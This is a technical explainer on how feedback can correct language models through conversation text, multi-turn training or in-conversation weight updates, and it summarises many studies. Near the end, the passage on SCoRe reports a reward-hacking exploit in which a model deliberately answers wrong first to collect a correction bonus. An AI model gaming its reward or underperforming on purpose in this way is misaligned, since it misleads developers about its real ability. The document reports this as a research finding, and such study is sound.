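# Updating a model's weights from feedback during a conversation, compared with prompting and multi-turn training

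## Three ways to make a correction stick

People often have to correct a large language model during a conversation, and a developer can handle these corrections in three ways. In prompt-based correction, the user's words stay in the conversation as text and the model's weights do not change. In offline multi-turn training, the developer collects conversations that contain feedback and second attempts, and trains a later version of the model on them. In an in-conversation weight update, software around the model uses the feedback to change some of its weights immediately, so the next answer comes from a slightly different model.

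Commercial assistants rely mainly on the conversation text. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that the major platforms never update weights for an individual user. A programmer who prefers one naming style therefore has to repeat the preference or rely on a stored summary that may lose it.

### Weights and context

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the billions of numbers that turn an input text into a prediction. Training runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. The weights determine what the model can do at the start of a conversation, including which function names it associates with a software library. They normally stay fixed after release. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer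 science department, describes a deployed model's weights as static.

The context is the text a model processes when it generates a response: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any attached documents. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Anthropic's recent models accept up to one million tokens. Each turn lengthens the context, and the model's accuracy and recall decline as it grows.

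The model retains nothing between turns. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, a program that calls Claude through the standard interface resends the entire conversation with every new message. The program can include assistant messages that Claude never wrote. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation. The stored copy expires five minutes after the last request, and the servers delete it within an hour of its last use.

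A server can use a key–value cache to store the intermediate results that the model has already computed for a text. This saves time and money, but the cached text still counts towards the context length limit, and the server could recompute everything in the cache from the text and the weights.

Developers keep a model's weights fixed for several reasons, one of which is that later changes could make safety and capability test results out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual sequence with an imaginary coding assistant. The developer trains it, freezes its weights, evaluates it, and then deploys it for months. Updates also take computing time, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on others, as Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where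 Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, raises the related worry that enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would make a model forget its initial training.

Some chatbots appear to remember their users. Transformer gives the example of Claude, which stores information from chats in a separate database and can look it up later. The model's weights stay the same, and the retrieved information is added to the context as text.

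### One rejected line of code

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a violin plot, a chart of how data are distributed, using the Python plotting library Seaborn. Seaborn 0.13.0 deprecated the `bw` argument in favour of two new ones, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The assistant writes `bw_adjust=1.5`, and the user replies, "Wrong, we are on an older Seaborn. Use `bw`."

The example reverses a real case from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), a set of 328 programming problems that each require a particular library version. In that case, the problem specified version 0.13.0, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini used the old `bw`, and the code failed an automatic test.

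Such errors arise because large projects often stay on old library versions for a long time, while training compresses code written for many versions into one set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Stating the required version in the prompt did not measurably improve results, but supplying relevant documentation raised accuracy at choosing the right function by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the Seaborn exchange, "Use `bw`" therefore probably helps more than "we are on an older Seaborn". The models in this test had no tools, and an assistant that inspects the installed library could do better, if something prompts it to look.

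**Through the conversation text.** The user's reply joins the list of messages, so on the next turn the model processes it along with the original request and the rejected code, which makes `bw` a more likely continuation. This can work well. When Misra and colleagues gave each model the error message from a failed test and the model's own explanation of its code, success rates on a separate set of hidden tests rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points for most models, and from 44% to 68% for GPT-4.1-mini.

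The next morning the user opens a new conversation. Its context is empty, and the assistant is as likely to write `bw_adjust` as it was before the correction. A memory feature could extend the correction to the user's later conversations by saving a note such as "this project uses an older Seaborn", as long as the application keeps the note and inserts it.

**Through training.** The developer logs the request, the response and the user's next message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, a 2026 paper on learning from such logs, uses this format. The developer then trains on this exchange together with many others to produce the weights of a new version. The correction is not stored separately in those weights, so its effect remains for everyone who uses the new version even if the developer deletes the log.

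The Seaborn correction is awkward here because it is right for this project but wrong for any project on version 0.13.0. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), one reply may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A model would improve by learning to check which version a project uses, but learning to prefer `bw` everywhere would only replace one error with another.

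In **a weight update during the conversation**, the system converts the user's reply into a score, calculates a small change to the weights that makes the rejected response less probable, and applies that change before the model answers again. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach and an algorithm for it, ROSA. The method also keeps the user's words in the context, so it supplements prompt-based correction. In the paper's main tests, the system discards the change after each problem, which makes it a reset update. A persistent update would stay in place for later conversations and raise the same difficulty about other Seaborn versions as training does.

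### Policy, reward and the size of a change

Research on weight updates uses terms from reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a given context. Suppose the assistant can answer the plotting request in only two ways, and its policy is to write `bw_adjust` with probability 0.8 and `bw` with probability 0.2.

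A reward is a number that represents how good a response was. In the simplest version Wei and colleagues use, an accepted response gets +1 and a rejected one gets −1.

An update should raise the expected reward. One rejection is thin evidence, however, and a large change to the policy may disturb answers that were fine. Many algorithms therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the new policy and the old one, and they measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy *q* and an old policy *p* it is

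KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) · ln[*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses *y*. If an update moves the assistant from 0.8 and 0.2 to an even 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223.

A bolder move, to 0.1 and 0.9, gives about 1.146, roughly five times as much. Leaving the policy alone gives zero.

Suppose `bw` earns a reward of +1 and `bw_adjust` earns −1. The even policy then has an expected reward of 0, and the bolder policy has 0.8. Subtracting the divergence penalty gives scores of −0.22 and −0.35, so the even policy is better. If the developer halves the penalty's weight, the scores become −0.11 and 0.23, and the bolder policy is better. A weaker penalty therefore lets one complaint move the model further.

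A developer can leave the base model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that can be swapped or deleted. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two narrow ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 LoRA adapter needs 131,072, less than 1% as many.

### When a change happens and how far it reaches

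Descriptions of models that learn from their users tend to confuse how soon a change happens with how far it reaches. The phrase "real time" is an example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a cycle that turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights of the company's Composer model, checks the result against test suites and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, by which time the user with the Seaborn problem has probably moved on, but the new weights reach everyone who uses that version of the model. Wei and colleagues use "real-time" for a change that takes effect before the next answer and lasts for one problem.

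Dennis and colleagues tested another combination, in a system that runs overnight for one user at a time. A language model extracts facts from the day's conversations and writes about twenty short practice dialogues for each fact, and a training run then fits a LoRA adapter to those dialogues. In the intended use, the next day starts with an empty context and the updated adapter. The sample facts in their paper include a false one, that Python's standard library has no `hmac.new()` function. An adapter that learned this error would carry it into the user's later conversations, with no visible note to show where it came from.

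Mirtaheri and colleagues keep an adapter for one deployment, such as an assistant that works on a single code repository, and leave the base model unchanged for all others. This is the most natural scope for the Seaborn correction, because the user's coworkers on the project also need the older argument, and the user may need the newer one on another project.

| Where the correction goes | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
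|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Next turn | Until the conversation ends or the text leaves the context | One conversation |
| Memory note in a database | When the application adds it to the context | Until someone deletes the note | Usually one user |
| Temporary weight change (Wei and colleagues) | Next turn | Until the current problem ends | One conversation |
| Nightly adapter (Dennis and colleagues) | Next day | Until the developer replaces or deletes the adapter | One user |
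| Deployment adapter (Mirtaheri and colleagues) | After each round of attempts at a task | Throughout the deployment | One repository, database or set of applications |
| Frequent retraining (Jackson and colleagues) | After about five hours | Until later training reverses it | All users of that version |
| Training before a release | At the release | As long as the version is in use | All users of that version |

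The timing of a weight update does not determine how many users it affects. A company could, in principle, update weights that all its users share in the middle of one person's conversation, and that person's complaint would then change the next answer everyone gets.

### How Wei and colleagues rate the three routes

Wei and colleagues support their proposal with a table comparing the three routes, and its main ratings are below. Inference cost is the cost of running the model for users, as opposed to training it.

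| | Prompt-based correction | Offline multi-turn training | In-conversation weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional offline training cost | Zero | High | Zero |
| Inference cost | Low (long context) | Near zero | Low (computing the update) |
| Real-time adaptability | Low (depends on the context) | Low (policy stays fixed) | High (policy itself changes) |

They rate prompting low on adaptability because, in their tests on mathematics problems, models rarely solved a problem after failing it on the first attempt. They argue that multi-turn training requires expensive data and long training sequences, and that the mistakes in the training data may differ from those the finished model makes. An in-conversation update starts from an ordinary model and needs no extra training before release.

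These ratings are claims by researchers proposing their own method, and the table gives no measurements to support them. The row on inference cost is also inconsistent. It lists the extra computation for a long context only under prompting, but a model with multi-turn training also has to process the whole conversation, and so does ROSA, which keeps the text of the feedback.

The low rating for prompting is the most doubtful. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model a series of related tasks, 109 in all across four environments, and tested whether experience from earlier tasks helped with later ones. Without any adaptation, the model succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Placing records of earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4% under the best policy for choosing them. Of the two weight-update methods used alone, one raised the success rate to 37.0% and the other lowered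 it slightly, to 27.1%. The best combination of context and weight updates reached 51.6%. The experiment measured learning from one task to the next, scored by automatic graders, so it does not show how the methods compare when one user corrects one answer.

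## Correcting a model through the conversation text

In the Seaborn example, the conversation still contains the rejected line, with `bw_adjust=1.5`, after the user writes "Use `bw`". The next answer depends on how strongly the correction and the rejected line each influence the model.

### How fixed weights respond to new text

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes an internal state for each token, layer by layer, and in every layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The share that the current token takes from token *i* is

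*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where *s*ᵢ is a score for how well the two tokens match, and the sum runs over all tokens so far. The weights determine how the model computes these scores, and a correction leaves that computation alone. It only adds new tokens, with scores of their own.

The attention shares add up to one, so any attention to the rest of the conversation reduces the correction's share. Suppose the assistant is about to write the argument's name, and only two earlier tokens matter: the user's `bw`, with a score of 2, and the rejected `bw_adjust`, with a score of 1. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so more than a quarter of the information still comes from the wrong answer. A real model repeats this calculation many times in each of dozens of layers, and no single share decides the result. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in the open-weight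 model Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention on an earlier reply did not show whether that reply had affected the final answer.

The model computes its internal states for each token from only that token and the ones before it, so a user's objection doesn't change the states for the rejected code. Only the objection marks the code as wrong, and the model has to combine the two whenever it writes something new.

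A model does not always apply a correction properly. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using UMAP, a technique for simplifying complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to a similar technique. The model switched to t-SNE but kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the earlier reply was removed, the model wrote correct code.

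To find out how common this is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 responses by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. It flagged errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of the responses. In the largest group, 39 cases, the response kept the content or approach of an earlier answer although the user had asked for something else. Another 30 wrongly reused old code. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the responses. None of the 96 cases they retested still had the problem, so conversation length alone does not explain it. But some of the problems would probably have disappeared on a second run even with the original replies in place.

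### Six ways to correct a model with text

| Method | What the model reads on the next attempt | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A bare "try again" | The whole conversation and the news that the answer was wrong | The conversation, with every wrong answer |
| Written self-critique (Reflexion) | The task again, with notes on why earlier attempts failed | Usually the latest one to three notes |
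| A prompt rewritten from criticism (TextGrad) | The revised prompt | The revised prompt |
| Test-time preference optimisation | A strong answer, a weak answer and written advice on improving the strong one | The highest-scoring answer |
| A fresh start | One new message with all the requirements | The new conversation |
| A saved note | A later request, with any notes that the application retrieves | The note, until someone deletes it |

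A bare "try again" rules out one answer but leaves the model to find the mistake. Models often fail to use even this small amount of information. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, some of them multiple-choice. A model that crossed off every rejected option would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt, but the models often went back to the same one or two options.

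In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model attempts a task, and an evaluator, which may be a test, a simple rule or another language model, scores the attempt. A language model then reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short explanation of the failure. The next attempt starts from the beginning with that explanation in the context.

Shinn and colleagues had an agent write notes on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent without the notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, retrying without notes solved none of the questions the model had failed at first. When the model already had the right passages,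 the notes raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, and accuracy was 8 points higher than when the model was shown only its last attempt. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and in the question-answering test an automatic check against the known answer determined when the model tried again, which the user has to decide in an ordinary conversation.

In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad uses the term for criticism written by a language model, which involves no derivatives. The model criticises an output and then revises the prompt to address the criticism. The revised prompt replaces the old one, so it can include the correction and leave out the wording that caused the misunderstanding.

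Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Words & Weights*, apply the same idea to the user's reply. Their ROSA2 algorithm, the successor to ROSA, rewrites a vague complaint as a precise instruction before the model answers again, and updates some of the model's weights. If the user gives no explanation, ROSA2 writes an instruction based on the failed answer. Rewriting can help with a message like "no, the other way", but the new instruction may not be what the user meant.

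Test-time preference optimisation uses a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer, in place of the user. The system of Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Test-time Preference Optimization*, works as follows:

1. The language model writes several answers to a question, and the reward model scores them.
2. The language model compares the best answer with the worst and explains the difference.
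3. It writes advice on improving the best answer further, and uses this advice to write new ones.
4. The reward model scores the new answers, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds.

The user receives the answer with the highest score. With two rounds and five answers at a time, this method won 53.5% to 74.2% of comparisons against the best of 30 or 60 independent answers, depending on the benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. It works only if the model can follow written advice. It also improves answers according to the reward model's general measure of quality, which doesn't account for this user's version of Seaborn.

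Of the six, only a saved note is meant to reach later conversations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has failed three times. The agent retrieves its records of the failures, concludes that it keeps leaving out the case of an empty input list, and stores that lesson. On the next attempt, it retrieves the lesson and checks for empty lists.

The wording of a note matters because the agent keeps a general rule and may never look at the original events again. "Check for empty inputs" is good advice almost anywhere, but "Use `bw`" is good advice only if the note also includes the project and the version.

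### How well models follow a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when users give them information in pieces. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of task such as coding, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into parts. In one original problem, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over the next few turns.

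A language model played the user and revealed at most one part of the instruction per turn. The researchers tested 15 models and ran every task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the instruction was spread over several turns. When the researchers put all the parts into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost very little information.

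The models kept most of their ability but became less consistent. Laban and colleagues compared ten runs of each task and found that the score at the 90th percentile, which represents a good run, fell by about 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A model that solved a problem in one conversation often failed it in another.

One reason is that the models tended to answer before they had all the information. They filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own early answers. Each later message was in effect a correction, although the simulated user never pointed out a mistake. The conversations were artificial, and most of the tasks had a checkable answer. The scoring favoured the long conversations, though, because a model got credit for its best answer at any turn.

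Newer models have narrowed the gap. In a retest by Laban's team, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks (The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*). Li and colleagues tested five models in September 2026 and found losses from 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*).

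*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap the same month. The eight models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in parts. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30 points, twice as much as in the other test, even though both tests drew on the tasks of Laban and colleagues. The size of the gap depends on how researchers choose tasks and run the conversations.

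The drop also depends on the subject. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on coding tasks, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split database tasks, despite large differences in size and general ability. This seems to reflect a limit in the tasks or the scoring as much as a weakness in the models. The best models at the end of 2026 are stronger than any in these tests and may do better.

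Chen and colleagues also tested something close to a correction. In one of their problems the user is buying four bags and then suggests two. The user confirms the change in one version of the conversation and drops it in another. The averages for the multi-turn conversations were:

| What the user does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives the requirements and nothing else | 55.4% |
| Adds two messages that only clarify a requirement | 51.0% |
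| Proposes a change and confirms it | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and withdraws it | 47.4% |

Most of the drop in accuracy after a confirmed change comes from the two extra messages, since harmless clarifications lower accuracy almost as much. A withdrawn proposal lowers accuracy further, and many of the new errors contain the number or condition that the user cancelled.

### Starting again

If the old answers get in the way, a user can start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend first asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into the new conversation. Their data offer a good test of this advice, because after a failed conversation they restated all the requirements in one last message and let the model try again. The published version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) adds that this message also told the model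 its earlier solutions were incorrect.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in parts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Requirements in parts, then restated in a last message | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| The same list in a new conversation | 84.4% | 90.9% |

In the last two rows, the model gets the same list of requirements. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the failed conversation came before the list, even though it had more chances to answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Even a complete, explicit correction did not fully cancel the effect of the earlier text.

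Another approach is to rewrite the user's scattered messages automatically. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a "mediator" that turns them into a clear instruction for the assistant and finds that this recovers a substantial part of the lost performance.

Removing old replies can also remove something useful. Li and colleagues, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed finished conversations after replacing each of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 13 points on coding, probably because later coding requests build on code the model has already written. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length gave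 nearly the same average result, so the benefit does not come from shortening the conversation.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome, but more than half of all replacements made no difference. A reply's distance from the final request had almost no bearing on the effect, so it would be hard to know in advance which reply to replace. Some of the improvements were luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest cases twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

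A compromise is to shorten the replies. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as or better than those from the full conversation, but deleting the entire history made answers much worse. In the Seaborn case, the user could start a new conversation with the working parts of the script and the instruction to use `bw`, leaving out the rejected line.

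### When correct feedback does not help

A fresh start cannot help much if the model fails to use a clear, accurate correction in the conversation. Jiang and colleagues measured how well models use such corrections. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and wrote feedback for the model under test. A filter hid the final answer from that model. The researchers estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it made full use of the feedback, and compared this with the accuracy it reached after up to ten attempts.

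Every model fell short of the estimated ceiling, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the ceiling on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers classified the errors that the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, never corrected. In most cases, the feedback was sound but the model failed to apply it.

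The cause is still unclear. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained the results, and different models got stuck on different questions. Forcing more variety into the answers and discarding ones the model had already tried helped but did not close the gap. The models are from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures are out of date.

Newer evidence is more favourable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports an experiment in which models revised flawed answers with and without a user's comments. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comments and 70% without them. A small model fixed it in 53% with them and 26% without. The small model gained more, but it still failed to fix nearly half of the problems even with the comments.

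### Missing facts and missing skills

Wei and colleagues argue in *Words & Weights* that prompting cannot make up for abilities a model lacks. To support this, they tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on competition mathematics over ten turns. Rewriting the prompt with TextGrad helped at first, then stopped helping. When they froze the prompt at the fifth turn and began updating the model's weights, accuracy rose again.

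This is weaker support than it seems, because updating weights alone also stalled, and accuracy rose again when the researchers switched from weights to prompts. The experiment shows that the two methods complement each other, but not that the model lacked an ability. A reward of +1 or −1 can make some of the answers the model can already produce more likely, but it could not teach a missing mathematical method by itself, since it contains no mathematics.

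Text can supply a missing fact, as the documentation did in the tests by Cipollone and colleagues. The Seaborn assistant can already write a plotting call and needs only the right name.

Models that lose performance in long conversations can solve the same tasks when everything is in one message, so the losses don't come from a lack of skill. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to imitate their own single-message behaviour, without a stronger model as a teacher. This brought their performance in conversation to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

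Skills are harder to supply through feedback. Jiang and colleagues tested models on two kinds of five-digit multiplication. On ordinary decimal problems, the two Claude models reached nearly perfect accuracy after feedback. On problems that followed the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which counts in sixteens, no model got above 20% after ten attempts, even though the feedback drew on complete worked solutions. Some of the feedback was faulty because GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote it, was not good at hexadecimal arithmetic either, but the models still scored below a ceiling that allowed for this.

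A model may be able to repeat the rules of a procedure but not follow them reliably. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit products, before any additions. If a model gets each product right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 25 right with probability 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. At 95% per product, the probability falls to about 28%. An explanation gives the model the steps to take, but it may do little to make each step more reliable. That usually takes training or a tool such as a calculator.

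Text in the conversation cannot change a model's weights, but it can provide facts, break a task into steps that the model already performs well, and bring out abilities that a muddled conversation had obscured. The claim that prompting cannot add ability is therefore too broad. Prompting works poorly, however, when the model is unreliable at the individual steps.

### Where text has the advantage

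A written correction can give far more detail than a reward. A score of −1 shows only that the answer was bad, whereas the Seaborn user's reply names the right argument and the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Detail matters most in long tasks because, as Shinn and colleagues point out, a single score at the end does not show which of many actions caused the failure. A written reflection can name the action and suggest another.

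People can also read and edit a written correction. If the assistant has saved the note "always use `bw`", the user can add "on projects with Seaborn older than 0.13.0". If the user deletes the note, it no longer affects later conversations, because the weights never changed. Users can't find and edit a sentence this way in an adapter like the one Dennis and colleagues train overnight.

Deleting a mistake from the conversation is safer than contradicting it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, users who withdrew a proposal still got worse answers than users who had never made one. The proposal stays in the context when a user adds "ignore that", but a program that resends the conversation on every turn can delete it.

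## Training on multi-turn conversations before or between releases

A program that deletes a withdrawn proposal fixes only the current conversation. The model's weights have not changed, so it will handle the next withdrawn proposal just as badly. To make a lasting improvement, a developer can train the model on conversations that contain corrections.

### What the model learns to imitate

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects conversations and adjusts the weights to make the recorded assistant replies more probable. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives `bw` a probability of 0.2 after the user writes "Use `bw`", the loss for that token is 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.8 cuts it to 0.22. The user's messages are part of the context, but developers usually leave them out of the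 loss because the model does not have to write them.

The Seaborn conversation contains a wrong assistant reply followed by a correct one. If the loss covers both, training also makes the wrong reply more likely. To teach correction, the developer should compute the loss only on the second reply and keep the first in the context as an example of a mistake.

Training a model to imitate every reply in a conversation log can make it worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in real conversations. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Some of the replies came from models weaker than Qwen3-4B, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than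 half of the conversations.

### Learning to repair someone else's mistakes

Even with carefully selected replies, the mistakes in recorded conversations come from a different model or an earlier version of the same one. The model in training therefore learns to repair mistakes that may differ from those it will make and have to repair after release.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) measured this mismatch. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs of wrong and right programs for the same task. After training, the model repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. Before training, revision had raised its accuracy by three percentage points.

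RISE, a method that Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, proposed the same year, takes the mistakes from the model in training:

1. The current model attempts a problem several times in a row. After each attempt, it reads a fixed message telling it that the answer is wrong and that it should try again.
2. The developer obtains a better answer for each attempt, either from a stronger model or by sampling 16 answers from the same model and keeping the best.
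3. Training makes the better answers more probable in a context that contains the model's own failed attempts. Answers with higher rewards count for more.
4. The new model produces new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In the last two columns, the most common of five answers wins.

| Model | One answer | Five independent answers | Five successive attempts |
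|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 10.5% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama 2 7B after two rounds of RISE | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 33.7% | 49.4% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B after one round | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B after one round on its own answers only | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

After training, Llama 2 gained 17.7 points when it made five successive attempts instead of one, and Qu and colleagues emphasise this gain. Voting among five independent answers, without any correction, gave 13.7 of those points. The remaining 4 points, and the corresponding 8.6 for Mistral, are better evidence that the models learned to use their failed attempts. When no stronger model supplied better answers, Llama 3 did worse with successive attempts than with independent ones. Qu and colleagues expected this variant to need more rounds of training, but had the computing resources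 for only one.

RISE's developers also did not expect it to help with questions that depend on missing knowledge. A model that has never seen the name of a Seaborn argument can't find it by reconsidering its answer, and training the model to keep revising may only teach it to make up a name.

### One reward for a whole conversation

In each round, RISE trains the model to imitate a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new conversations during training, and software scores the results. Training then makes replies from conversations with above-average scores more probable and other replies less probable.

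A common algorithm, GRPO, runs the same task several times. For each run, it subtracts the average reward from the run's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards to get a score called the advantage. Suppose the assistant has four three-turn conversations about a violin plot, and only one ends with working code. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful conversation gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58.

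Every token the assistant wrote in the successful conversation receives the same 1.73, including any bad code in the first reply. A good first reply in a failed conversation receives −0.58. Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C3*, call rewarding the bad code "misguided reinforcement". Both errors partly average out over many conversations, but that takes a lot of data, and a bad habit that often appears in successful conversations can persist.

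The developer could measure what one turn contributed by holding the conversation up to that point fixed and trying several replies. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, points out that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Trying four replies at each of five turns produces 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. The developer could instead train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the conversation, but its errors can accumulate over a long exchange.

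Much recent work looks for ways to score individual turns with fewer resources. A language model can judge each reply. *ITPO*, a method described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), estimates each turn's value from changes in the trained model's own probabilities. Jian and colleagues identify passages of bad behaviour in successful conversations and reduce the credit those passages receive after the algorithm has computed the advantages. Adding the same information to the reward did not consistently help.

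In the Seaborn conversation, even a person would struggle to decide how much credit each reply deserves. The first reply was wrong, but it led the user to mention the version. Asking about the version would have been better, but a reward for the final plot doesn't directly show that.

### SCoRe and the model that stops correcting

Kumar and colleagues limited the problem to two attempts at a question. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but did not increase the gain from the first to the second. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which they call behaviour collapse. On the training problems, this gets as much reward as real correction does, so the reward does not favour learning to self-correct.

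Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model therefore cannot raise its score by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

bonus = α · (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, used α = 10 when they re-ran SCoRe. With that value, fixing a wrong answer earns 11 on the second attempt, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 10.

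If the first attempt also gets credit for a bonus like this, the model can earn the most reward by deliberately getting the answer wrong and then fixing it. Abbasloo and Cheng report this kind of exploit while developing their own method. It does not seem to have happened in the original SCoRe experiment on mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy rose.

That experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 competition problems:

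| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

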